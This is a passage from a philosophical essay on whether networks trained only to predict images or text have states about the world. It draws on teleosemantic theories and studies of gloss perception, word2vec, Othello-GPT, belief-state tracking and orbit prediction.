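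A drawback is that the training record no longer determines the content of the network's states. Suppose one team asks annotators which animal is in each photograph, and another asks which animal the photograph looks most like. Both groups of annotators label a wolf-coloured husky "wolf", which is a mistake for the first group and correct for the second. If the rest of their labels also agree, the two teams have identical datasets and can train identical networks. When both networks output "wolf" for another wolf-coloured husky, only the first team's network has made a mistake, and this difference is recorded only in the instructions to the annotators.

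## Can a network trained only to predict images be about the scene?

Labels can connect a network to surfaces or animals only if those things helped determine the labels. In self-supervised training on photographs, nobody measures a surface or names an animal, so if the network's states are about the things photographed, the photographs themselves must provide the connection.

### Three objectives built from images

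In reconstruction, one part of the network turns a photograph into a short list of numbers, called a code, and another part turns the code back into a photograph. The loss is the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixel values. A colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers. If the code holds only ten, the loss can be low only when those ten capture the main ways the photographs differ. Some networks instead output a probability for every possible pixel value and are trained with the same loss as a language model.

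In masked training, the program hides many square patches of each photograph, the network predicts them from the visible ones, and the loss measures how much the predictions differ from the originals.

Contrastive training has no pixel targets. The program makes two versions of each photograph, for example by cropping it in two places and altering the colours. The network f turns every version into a code of length 1, so the dot product of two codes is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For a version x and its partner x⁺,

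loss = −log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the partner and the versions of other photographs, and the constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose τ is 0.5 and there are three other photographs. The loss is 0.34 if the partners have identical codes at right angles to the rest, and 1.39 if the network gives every photograph the same code. Training therefore favours codes that stay the same when the program alters a photograph but differ from one photograph to another.

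The target in each case is more data, either pixels or the code of another image. One might conclude that the hidden states represent only pixels, so that a network could be wrong about a masked patch but never about a surface. Millikan's theory seems to support this view for masked training, because the part of the network that fills in a patch succeeded when the masked pixels had certain values, whatever kind of surface had produced them.

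A state can help to predict pixels by carrying information about the surface. Suppose half the surfaces in a collection are glossy and half are matte. On glossy surfaces, one covered pixel in five belongs to a highlight and has the value 0.9. All other covered pixels, on both kinds of surface, have the value 0.4. A network that can't distinguish the two kinds does best by always predicting 0.45, with an expected squared error of 0.0225. Distinguishing them lets it predict 0.5 for glossy surfaces and 0.4 for matte ones, which lowers the error to 0.02. Training therefore favors a state that carries information about gloss, even though the loss has no term for it.

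Neander's theory allows such a state to be about the surface. The gloss causes both the visible highlights and the hidden ones, and the network could respond to the gloss by responding to the visible pixels. The state helped only with predicting more pixels. This would explain why training kept it, but would not be part of its content, just as the nutritional value of worms is not part of what the toad sees. The argument is weaker for plain reconstruction, where the network receives the same pixels it has to produce.

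### Gloss without labels

*Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss* (Storrs, Anderson and Fleming, 2021) tested whether training on pixels can produce states that track a surface property. A glossy surface reflects some light as a mirror does. The resulting highlights depend on the lighting and the surface's shape as well as its material, so the same material can produce very different images.

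A graphics program drew 10,000 images of bumpy surfaces seen from above, about half of them glossy and half nearly matte. The colour, bump depth and camera position varied at random, and the lighting came from one of six real places, such as a beach or a church. Storrs and colleagues trained ten networks, each from different random weights, to give the pixel values of these images a high probability. One part of each network compressed the image into a code of ten numbers, and another predicted the image pixel by pixel from the top left corner, using the code and the preceding pixels. For comparison, they trained ten other networks to classify the same images as glossy or matte, using true labels from the graphics program.

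In the raw pixel values, glossy and matte surfaces were thoroughly mixed. In the codes of the unlabelled networks, matte surfaces formed one large cluster and glossy surfaces formed several small ones, which corresponded to where the light came from. Within these clusters, images with similar lighting directions and similar bumps lay close together. A linear classifier, which draws a flat boundary through these codes, correctly distinguished glossy from matte in 99.3 per cent of new images, compared with 99.4 per cent for the labelled networks. Lighting and the depth of the bumps were easier to read from the unlabelled networks, because the labelled ones had separated glossy from matte but largely mixed up everything else.

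This classifier is a probe, so, as with Othello-GPT, editing the states is a better test of whether the network itself uses the distinction. Storrs and colleagues moved codes in the direction that the classifier associated with gloss and used the network to generate new images from them. The images looked steadily glossier to 20 people, and more matte when the codes moved the other way. The part of the network that predicts pixels evidently uses this direction.

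People systematically misjudge gloss, often seeing a bumpier surface as glossier when the material is the same. To look for similar mistakes in the networks, Storrs and colleagues used the distance of a code from the classifier's boundary as the network's gloss value. One group of people rated 50 new surfaces. Two other groups compared surfaces within 20 sequences in which only the depth of the bumps increased. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and negative for anything worse.

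| Predictor of people's judgements | Gloss ratings | Effect of deeper bumps (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained without labels | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Networks trained on true gloss labels | 0.40 | −1.45 |
| True reflectance | 0.73 | Predicts no effect |

The unlabelled networks predicted the ratings better than the true reflectance did. For 18 of the 20 sequences, they also predicted whether apparent gloss would change steadily or peak partway. Networks trained on exact gloss values estimated gloss almost perfectly and didn't show the errors typical of people, so the images contained enough information to avoid those errors. The gap in the last column is partly due to Storrs and colleagues picking sequences on which the two kinds of network disagreed.

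More recent work suggests that human-like errors are weak evidence that a network represents the scene. Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026), in *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, collected judgements of 3,888 images from 295 people. People agreed closely with one another, but their average judgements correlated at only 0.52 with true reflectance. A network with a single filter, trained on these judgements, reached an average correlation of 0.65 with human judgements of images outside its training set. A much larger network, trained on true reflectance with extra images, correlated at about 0.9 with true reflectance but less than 0.5 with human judgements. The single filter responds mainly to small bright spots and diagonal streaks, so a network could share many human errors about gloss without having separated the material from the lighting. The main comparison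 did not include networks trained without labels, so those of Storrs and colleagues may work differently. Their codes are arranged by lighting and relief, which is better evidence of a connection with the scene than their errors are.

### When can images reveal what produced them?

Storrs and colleagues name two conditions for this kind of learning. A smaller number of underlying factors must cause the variation in the images, and different factors must affect the images in statistically different ways. Mathematicians who work on machine learning have studied when such conditions are enough.

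In 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues proved that contrastive training can recover the factors. In their setting, a list of numbers z describes each scene, and an unknown process g turns it into an image x = g(z). The main proof assumes that:

- g never produces the same image from two different scenes;
- the lists z are spread evenly over a sphere, and the codes lie on a sphere with the same number of dimensions;
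- the partner of an image comes from a scene z⁺ that is probably close to z, with probability proportional to exp(κ z·z⁺), where the constant κ sets how close; and
- the network reaches the lowest possible loss, with unlimited images for comparison.

The loss is lowest when f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often two images occur as partners than they would by chance. Under these assumptions that logarithm is κ z·z⁺ plus a constant. If the scales match, the codes must therefore have the same dot products as the scenes:

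f(x)·f(x⁺) = z·z⁺

The only maps of a sphere that preserve every dot product are rotations and reflections. The ideal code is therefore the list of factors, possibly rotated or reflected, even though the network never received the factors. With different assumptions about partners, Zimmermann and colleagues could recover each factor separately, but not its order, sign or scale.

Locatello and colleagues had proved in 2019 that single images, with no information about which ones belong together, cannot separate the factors without further assumptions. Suppose a scene has two independent factors, a for gloss and b for relief, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

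u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

Then u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Any process that draws images from a and b can be rewritten to draw them from u and v, because a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2. Each image is equally likely under both processes, so no number of images can show which process made them. But a change in gloss alone changes both u and v. The proof shows that whenever there are two or more independent factors, infinitely many mixtures of this kind fit the images equally well. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks and found that random starting weights and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

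A code for u and v carries as much information about the scene as a code for a and b, so this impossibility result does not favour the view that content stops at the pixels. The images do not determine whether a particular unit stands for gloss or for a mixture of gloss and relief. This question resembles the dispute over whether the frog's state means "food" or "small dark moving thing" more than it resembles the distality problem. In the networks of Storrs and colleagues, the whole code predicted gloss much better than any one of its ten numbers, so if anything in those networks represents gloss, it is a direction in the code and not a single unit.

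The recovery result gives more support to content about the scene, but it depends on assumptions. One is that different scenes give different images. A shaded white sheet and a brightly lit grey card violate this assumption when they send the same 27 units of light, and no training objective can enable a network to recover reflectance from such a patch alone. The result also depends on the assumption about partners. If the program doubles every pixel value in one version of a photograph, that version resembles the same scene under twice as much light. Training then favours a code that ignores overall brightness, which the engineer had already decided doesn't matter when choosing this alteration.

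Even where the assumptions hold, the proof does not show whether the code represents the scene or the image. If every scene has its own image, a code that corresponds perfectly to scenes also corresponds perfectly to images. However, the code places two images close together when their scenes are alike, even if their pixels are not. Someone who thinks that representing something consists in sharing its structure could take this as a reason to think the code represents the scene. On other theories of content, the proof shows only that the code contains information about the scene.

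Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues that the further assumptions can come from a network's design, which succeeds at recognising objects because it fits the structure of the physical world. His example is a greyscale photograph of a cat with about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible levels. There are far more possible images of that size than atoms in the universe, so no system could memorise a response to each. He concludes that any system that behaves intelligently in the world must contain states that reflect the world's structure. This helps explain why networks trained on pixels often develop states that follow surfaces and objects. But such a state could do this by following the image features that surfaces and objects regularly cause, and it would still be unclear whether it represents those features or the surfaces and objects themselves.

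### Constancy and the gloss network

Schulte's *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018) revises Neander's theory to explain why perception represents external objects rather than light or retinal images. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* illustrates the proposal with a toad. An object 1 centimetre high takes up 2 degrees of the retinal image when it is far away and 32 degrees when it is close, but the toad's T5.2 cells fire in both cases. The object was present every time this response helped ancestral toads catch prey, while the type of retinal pattern varied. Schulte infers that the toad's visual system has the function of responding to the object rather than to any particular retinal pattern.

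A critic could still combine the retinal patterns into one long disjunction ("this pattern, or that one, or that one") that was present every time. Schulte therefore adds that a state's content is the most natural, meaning the least disjunctive, of its normal causes. If several causes are equally natural, the content is the most immediate of them. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* explains the last condition with Schulte's imaginary insects, which turn red when they eat potassium, a substance toads need. Redness and potassium are equally natural causes of the toad's response, but redness is more immediate, so the toad's state represents something red.

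The gloss network has a form of constancy. Its codes for matte surfaces stay together when the colour, lighting and bumps vary, and it predicted gloss as well for new shapes and lighting as for familiar ones. Nearly all the training images with codes on the glossy side of the boundary showed a glossy surface, but no single arrangement of pixels appeared in all of them. If training gave these codes a function, Schulte's proposal seems to imply that the function is to respond to glossy surfaces.

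When the bumps grew deeper, the gloss value changed even though the material stayed the same, so constancy failed. On Schulte's proposal, the network may then have misrepresented how glossy the surface was. But the training images contained only two groups of surfaces, and the surfaces in the sequences were all fairly glossy. If the state represents only that a surface is glossy, it may have been correct for all of them. The claim of misrepresentation is easier to defend for five further networks that Storrs and colleagues trained on surfaces with every degree of gloss between those two groups, and which made very similar predictions.

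Balthazar objects to Schulte that constancy mechanisms themselves respond to more abstract properties of the light. One simple mechanism treats the region with the highest luminance as white. Suppose a white surface with a reflectance of 1 lies next to a grey one with a reflectance of 0.5. Under an illumination of 6 they send luminances of 6 and 3, and under an illumination of 3 they send 3 and 1.5. The white surface looks white in both cases, but it also has the highest luminance in both. If the illumination is then 3 on the white surface and 9 on the grey one, the luminances are 3 and 4.5, and the grey surface looks white. The state has followed the highest luminance, a property of the light that was also present every time a white surface caused the state.

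The naturalness condition does not clearly help, because "being the brightest region" is not a disjunction. Balthazar argues that reflectance may even be the less natural property, since very different physical mechanisms can give surfaces the same reflectance.

The gloss network is a good example of what Balthazar describes. Its gloss value fell when Storrs and colleagues reduced the contrast, sharpness or coverage of the highlights. When they slid the highlights sideways, out of line with the bumps, the value did not measurably change. People see bright patches as highlights only if they fit the shape of the surface. The network's state therefore seems to follow a combination of image features, and deeper bumps presumably alter those features. If the state represents that combination, the network made no mistake about the sequences.

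Storrs and colleagues attribute this insensitivity to their training images, which were still pictures with little information about three-dimensional shape, and suggest training on moving or stereoscopic images. But passing the test would not show that a network represents surfaces. A single filter can hardly model a surface's shape, yet in the experiments of Morimoto and colleagues even the single-filter network usually gave lower gloss values when the highlights moved out of place.

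A defender of Schulte could point out that highlights always matched the bumps during training. Misplaced highlights are then like the experimenter's pellets, an abnormal cause that had no part in giving the state its function. This explains how the network could be wrong about the altered images, but not why the state's function concerned gloss. A toad goes hungry if it responds to worm-like images when there are no worms, whereas the network's loss would have been just as low if the same images had come from something other than glossy surfaces. Constancy gives some reason to think that the network's state is about surfaces, but a weaker one than in the toad's case, because training measured only how well the network predicted pixels.

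Garson prefers a solution that Dretske proposed in 1986. A kangaroo rat might detect rattlesnakes by sight and by sound and later learn to detect them by smell. Because it can always learn new signs, no fixed list of sensory patterns gives the content of its state, and only the snake stays the same. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that Garson's criticisms fail and defends the original proposal. Dretske's solution would not help with a network whose weights stay fixed after training, since it can't learn new signs.

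### Agreement between networks

Some researchers compare networks to find out whether their states are connected to the world. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, the hidden states of different networks become more alike as the networks become larger and more capable, even if some learned from images and others from text, because all of them approach a single statistical model of reality. Such growing similarity between image and text networks would be surprising if the image networks' states were only about pixels.

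To compare two networks, researchers give both the same items, for example as photographs to one and captions to the other, and calculate how similar each network's hidden states are for every pair of items. Some measures compare the whole pattern of similarities, while neighbour overlap compares only each item's nearest neighbours. If three of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, its overlap is 0.3.

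Huh and colleagues supported the hypothesis with an idealised mathematical argument similar to the one behind the recovery result. In certain forms of contrastive training, the similarity between the codes for two observations comes to reflect how much more often those observations occur together than they would by chance. If every event has its own image and its own caption, this quantity is the same for a pair of events as for their images or their captions. The white sheet and the grey card violate this assumption too.

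Gröger and colleagues challenged the measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Landau and Keren report in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) that larger networks have more chances of accidental similarity, and that much of the apparent alignment disappeared when Gröger and colleagues controlled for this. According to Shi, Han and colleagues in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), neighbour overlap still grew with network size after the correction, but most of the growth disappeared in centred kernel alignment, which measures the whole pattern. Gröger and colleagues therefore defend a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis that only local neighbourhoods converge. Shi and colleagues add that the Platonic hypothesis claims agreement at the top of an ordering of criteria, while its main evidence, neighbour overlap, is near the bottom.

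Landau and Keren argue that even strong alignment between networks would not determine what their states represent. If a state correlates with several things, the corresponding state in another network may correlate with all of them too. Two healthy frogs presumably respond similarly to passing insects, but this similarity does not show whether their states represent flies or small dark moving things. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

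Alignment measures of this kind also cannot detect the mixtures of factors that images fail to rule out. Replacing a and b with u and v leaves every dot product between codes unchanged, so a network with separate units for gloss and relief would align perfectly with one whose units each combined the two. Poor alignment is equally hard to interpret, because networks that compute the same function can have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity, as Theiss and colleagues showed. Agreement between image and text networks is evidence against contents that involve only pixels, but it doesn't show whether the contents concern the things in a photograph or the ways people usually describe such photographs.

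Landau and Keren recommend identifying which states carry content and how they contribute to success or failure at a task, and they question whether anyone can assess content without specifying a task. The gloss network's task during training was to predict pixels. If a tile factory now attached the linear classifier to the network's code and used it to separate glossy tiles from matte ones, the code would serve a task whose success depends on the tiles. Millikan would then have a reason to say that the code is about gloss. That reason would come from the classifier's labels and the factory's use of the network. The pixel objective would have supplied only a code that made the tiles easy to classify.

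## Can a network trained only to predict text be about more than text?

A language model is connected to the world less directly than an image network is. The pixel values of a photograph depend physically on the surfaces in front of the camera, while the words of a text depend on what somebody chose to write, which may be a joke, a lie or a mistake. Several philosophers have argued that training on prediction alone cannot make a language model's states about anything beyond text.

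### A target made of words

Suppose a training text contains the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney". A model that gives "Canberra" a high probability after "is" gets a high loss, because the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the next word in the text. In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin applied a teleosemantic theory to such models and doubted that their outputs could be meaningful. According to Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Butlin's reason was that the prediction task concerns only probabilistic relations between words. A function that comes from this task would therefore have nothing to do with cities. Grindrod adds that Butlin has since modified his position.

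The objection still allows a model's states to represent features of text, and to be wrong about them. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "The keys to the cabinet", which should be followed by "are". To predict the verb, a model needs to register that the subject is plural. When researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's hidden states, its verbs agreed with their subjects less often. If the word "cabinet" caused the relevant state to mark the subject as singular, the state would misrepresent the sentence's grammar, whether or not any keys exist.

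Emily Bender and Alexander Koller supported the sceptical view with a thought experiment, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* retells. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never come across a coconut or a tree. Even if its replies fool both castaways, its signal for "coconut" does not seem to be about coconuts.

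Grindrod's own argument uses an artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. A model trained on a large body of text in this language would presumably predict new text well and write convincing passages. It would have been trained in the same way as an ordinary model, so the prediction task cannot by itself give a model a function that involves the world.

This resembles the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on random labels, with the same loss function as in ordinary training. But those networks failed on new photographs, whereas the model of the empty language would succeed on new text, so testing it on new examples would not reveal that anything was missing. The argument is convincing about the objective alone, but it leaves open what the same objective can do with text that people wrote about real things. Millière and Buckner warn that we can't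 infer that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that its training rewarded only prediction.

### Word vectors and their contexts

The philosopher Fintan Mallory began with word2vec, a much simpler system than a modern language model. Word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives each word a list of numbers, called a word vector or embedding. According to a summary of a talk on the project at Umeå University, Mallory chose word2vec because it is relatively straightforward and lacks the later refinements of language models.

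In one version of the method, a small network receives a word w and has to predict which words occur near it. The network has a vector v for each word it receives and a second vector u for each word it might predict. A training program shows it pairs of words that occurred close together in the text, mixed with k times as many pairs in which the program drew the second word at random. The network gives each pair a probability of being genuine, which rises with the dot product of the two vectors, and training adjusts both vectors to lower the loss. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that, if the vectors are long enough, the loss is lowest when

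v(w) · u(c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ] − log k

The ratio compares how often w and c occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose "sled" makes up one in 10,000 words of the whole text but one in 500 words near "husky". The ratio is 20 and its logarithm is about 3.0. With five random pairs for each genuine one, the dot product should be 3.0 − 1.6, or about 1.4. Real word vectors usually have only a few hundred numbers, so they can only approximate these values for a whole vocabulary. This limit forces words with similar contexts to have similar vectors.

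On Millikan's theory, the content of a state depends on what had to be true for the state's consumer to succeed. During training, the consumer of the vector for "husky" is the layer that turns it into predictions about neighbouring words. That layer succeeds when "sled" occurs near "husky" about as often as the dot product implies. Whether huskies pull sleds affects the layer's success only by affecting what people write. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory of this kind and concludes that the descriptive contents of word vectors are facts about the contexts in which words appear.

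Mallory also classes word vectors as what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe how things are and direct a consumer's action at the same time (discussed in *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*). The vector for "husky" would describe the word's contexts and also direct the next layer to give "sled" a higher probability.

This content can be false. If training stops early, the vectors may imply that "sled" is rarer near "husky" than it is. It is less clear which contexts count, those in the training text or those in English generally. If "husky" occurs only a few times in the training text, and by coincidence always near "Tuesday", a well-trained vector will describe that text correctly but not English.

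Mallory also argues that a change from one vector to another corresponds to a change in what the vectors represent. In the best-known example, the step from "man" to "woman" has roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen". Grindrod takes this to suggest that the vectors encode something like a feminine feature, even though the training text contained no explicit information about such features. On Mallory's account, the step can correspond to a shared difference in contexts, such as "she" and "her" occurring more often nearby. Both descriptions fit the vectors equally well, so the example does not show that word2vec represents women or queens.

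Engineers also use these vectors in other programs, such as those that translate text or judge whether a review is favourable. Those programs are new consumers, and on a consumer-based theory the same vector may have a new content in them. Mallory's conclusion is most secure for vectors in the network whose training produced them.

### Two conditions, and an argument from prediction

In the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's states can meet both conditions for being about something outside language. The states can carry information about that thing, and training can have selected them because they carry it.

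The argument for the first condition is also a reply to the octopus example. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they have heard or read what others say. Writers are in causal contact with the world, or with people who are, and their texts carry traces of it. A language model is one more link in this causal chain, but it is connected to the world only through people's words, whereas a person also sees and touches things.

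The second condition is harder to meet, because a state can carry information that training never selected it to carry. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it may serve by doing so. They think the clearest source of ultimate functions is further training on people's preferences for accurate answers. In their 2026 post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they argue "more tentatively" that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in formally constrained domains such as board games.

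The argument has three steps:

- There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Many different orders of moves, for example, lead to the same position in a game.
- A network could memorise what usually follows each sequence, or it could keep track of the situation and predict from that. Tracking the situation takes much less capacity when many sequences share one situation.
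- Training for low loss favours the more economical method, so it selects states because they carry information about the situation.

The third step relies on a link between prediction and compression. An ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store a token that the model gave probability p, so a token with probability one quarter takes two bits. The model with the lowest loss therefore compresses the text most. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the most efficient compression of text from a structured domain follows the causal structure that produced it.

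Even if that is true of the best possible compression, training may stop short of it. A network could combine thousands of partial rules, each easy to compute and usually right, without any state that tracks the situation as a whole. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect the argument to apply to general language models only in limited domains, because ordinary text has few rigid rules. Grindrod read the 2023 version of their paper as largely agreeing with Butlin about prediction. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts that the relevant kind of grounding is a relation to things in the world, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

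### The board behind the moves

The main evidence for the argument comes from Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a move can alter squares other than the one it is named after.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on about 20 million Othello games in which a program chose legal moves at random. The network received only the names of the squares played, such as "D3", and had to predict the next one. On new games, its preferred move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with about 93 per cent for an untrained network. To test whether the network was relying on memorised games, they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening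 moves and trained another network on the rest. On games with the missing opening, that network's preferred move was illegal in 0.02 per cent of cases.

The probes that read the board from the hidden states with an error of 1.7 per cent were themselves small networks. The same kind of probe had an error of about 26 per cent on an untrained network. Simpler, linear probes had errors above 20 per cent even on the trained network. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that this was because Li and colleagues had tested whether each disc was black or white, whereas the network's states distinguished the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent. This distinction also determines which moves are legal. When Nanda and colleagues tested for "mine" and "yours" instead, linear probes read the board almost perfectly.

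Li and colleagues then edited the hidden states to change one disc, and compared the moves the network now predicted with the legal moves on the edited board. They counted the legal moves the network missed and the illegal moves it included.

| Edited board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Could occur in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Could not occur in any legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

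The second row gives some reason to think that the state represents the board and not just the list of moves so far. The moves determine the board completely, so any state that carries information about the board also carries information about the moves. On a sequence reading, the state represents only that the list is one of those that lead to this board. But no list leads to a board that legal play cannot produce, and the network still predicted the moves that would be legal on such a board. A defender of the sequence reading would have to assign a group of lists to each square separately, which is possible but explains the predictions less simply than a board does.

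On Shea's account, the board is a good candidate for what the network's states represent. The network succeeds at predicting legal moves because its states correlate with the discs on each square, and those discs determine which moves are legal under the rules of Othello. Millikan's theory can give the same result, since the later layers succeeded in the past when the earlier ones represented the discs correctly. Mallory used a theory of that type to reach a conclusion about text, but word2vec's success did not require an intermediate object like a board.

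Neander's theory fits less easily, because it requires a state to respond causally to what it represents. The gloss on a surface causes the pixels that reach an image network. In Othello, however, the moves cause both the current board and the network's state. The current board affects only later moves, which the network has not yet received. A strictly causal theory therefore seems to imply that the state represents the moves, or earlier positions that constrained them.

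Later studies complicate the idea that the network represents the board. Millière and Buckner describe evidence from 2024 that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right result. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues took networks trained on Othello moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The resulting boards were often wrong, but they allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. This suggests that the networks track the board mainly as far as it affects the next move. A network state could still be about a single square even if simple rules produce it, just as the toad's T5.2 cells can represent a worm-like shape without a complete model of worms.

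In the random games there was also no physical board, only a record of one in the program that chose the moves. Transcripts of real tournaments, however, record games played on physical boards. Suppose a network is trained on such transcripts, and in one of them a clerk wrote "D3" when the player had moved to C3. If the network's state shows a disc on D3, it is right if it is about the board that the transcript implies, but wrong if it is about the board on the table. When such slips are common, training gives some support to the second reading, because the later moves were legal on the real board, and a network that treated an odd entry as a probable slip would predict those moves better.

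### Beliefs about a hidden machine

Most text leaves more doubt about its source than a list of Othello moves does. Imagine a machine with two internal states, A and B, that writes one letter at a time. In state A it writes x with probability 0.9, and in state B with probability 0.2. Otherwise it writes y. After each letter it stays in the same state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. Someone who sees only the letters starts with even odds. After an x, the probability that the machine was in A is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. Allowing for a possible switch, the probability that it is in A now is 0.69. If p is that probability, then

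p(next letter is x) = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

which gives 0.68. An ideal predictor can update p after each letter and needs nothing else from the past. In this setting p is called a belief, which implies nothing about a mind.

Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on letters from machines of this kind. One machine had three states and three letters. A belief about which state the machine is in consists of three probabilities, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The beliefs that an ideal predictor could reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's hidden states, each a list of 64 numbers, to these points. The fractal appeared in the mapped states, even though the network had been trained only on the letters.

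In a second machine, different beliefs can give the same forecast of the next digit. The machine writes two random digits, each 0 or 1, then writes 0 if they were the same and 1 if they differed, and starts again. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at the start of a group, after a first digit of 0, and after a first digit of 1. A network that kept only its forecast of the next digit would treat these three situations alike, even though the next two digits will match after a first 0 and differ after a first 1. In the trained network, the pattern of hidden states across the layers followed the 36 possible beliefs much better than it followed the next-digit probabilities.

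The hidden states therefore carry more than a forecast of the next token. But they might still be only about text, because each belief about such a machine corresponds to one forecast of the entire future sequence. All of these results are consistent with the view that the states represent which sequences are likely to follow.

There is a further difficulty, which the two-letter machine illustrates. Consider another machine with states C and D. It chooses a letter and its next state together, with these probabilities:

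| Current state | x, then C | x, then D | y, then C | y, then D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.712 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.112 |
| D | 0.132 | 0.168 | 0.068 | 0.632 |

The second machine writes x with probability 0.8 in state C and 0.3 in state D, so its states differ from A and B. But if both machines start with even odds between their states, they produce every sequence of letters with the same probability. If p is the belief that the first machine is in A, the belief that the second is in C is 1.4p − 0.2. After one x, these beliefs are 0.69 and 0.77, and both give a probability of 0.68 that the next letter is x. So a linear probe that can read one belief from a network can read the other equally well.

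Neither any amount of text nor any measurement of the network's hidden states can show which machine wrote the text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) reach a related result for models of text in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. Under certain assumptions about how hidden concepts generate tokens, next-token prediction yields states close to the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities, up to a linear transformation. This transformation can mix the concepts, much as a linear transformation could mix gloss and relief in an image code.

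Theories that appeal to causal history can settle which machine the network's states are about. If the first machine produced the training text, A and B caused the letters, and C and D were absent. On Neander's theory, the network's states could then have the function of responding to A and B. A network with identical weights, trained on the same letters from the second machine, would have states about C and D. The two networks would differ as Fred and Twin Fred did. Anyone who thinks that difference explains nothing can say instead that both networks represent what the two machines have in common, the pattern of letters they tend to produce.

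### Orbits without a force law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues chose sequences generated by a familiar process with a simple law. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' future positions from their earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals and coded as tokens. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

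In the simulation, Newton's law of gravitation governed the motion. The force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network whose states were organised around this law should quickly learn to output forces. They gave the trained network some further training on forces and examined the results. The forces it predicted were poor. They also used a program that searches for a simple formula to fit a set of numbers. Its formulas bore no resemblance to Newton's, and they changed with the sample of solar systems. For a comparison model that received the true masses and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law.

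A short law generated every sequence, but the network learned something other than that law. This is good evidence that accurate prediction need not give a network states about whatever produced its data. It also weakens the third step of Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument.

The network's states could still be about more than tokens, even though it failed to recover the force. If a planet on a circular orbit moves 10 degrees around its sun at each step, one can predict its path by adding 10 degrees each time, without knowing about masses or forces. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of real planets as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and his descriptions were about planets. The transformer may have states that carry information about the shape of an orbit and the planet's place on it. On Shea's account, such states would represent those features if they explain why the transformer's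 predictions succeed.

Burge's emphasis on constancy gives a reason to deny that the network represents force. Constancy for force would require the network to respond to the same force in the same way across different solar systems, and the changing formulas suggest that it does not. But the experiment tested what the network could learn easily from a little further training, and its states might contain information about force in a form that this training did not bring out.

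### Maps made from what people write

Some states of ordinary language models seem to mirror the world. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could recover the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of Llama 2, a family of language models. The hidden states for nearby places tend to be close together along the directions that correspond to latitude and longitude.

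A structural correspondence is a match between the relations among a network's states and the relations among things. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that such a match is not enough for representation, because correspondences are easy to find and a model might never use a particular one. According to Williams, a correspondence can give states content about the world only if the model exploits it in a way that explains the model's success at a task. This is a problem for a model confined to text, since all its tasks seem to be about text too. In the published version, Williams nevertheless calls it a "live empirical possibility" that text-based models meet the requirements.

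Geography shows why the requirement is hard to satisfy. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the locations of American cities from how often their names occurred in similar contexts in newspapers. The contexts in which city names appear therefore already roughly reflect where the cities are. If a model uses its map-like states to continue sentences about cities, it might succeed because those states match the cities' locations or because they match how people write about the cities.

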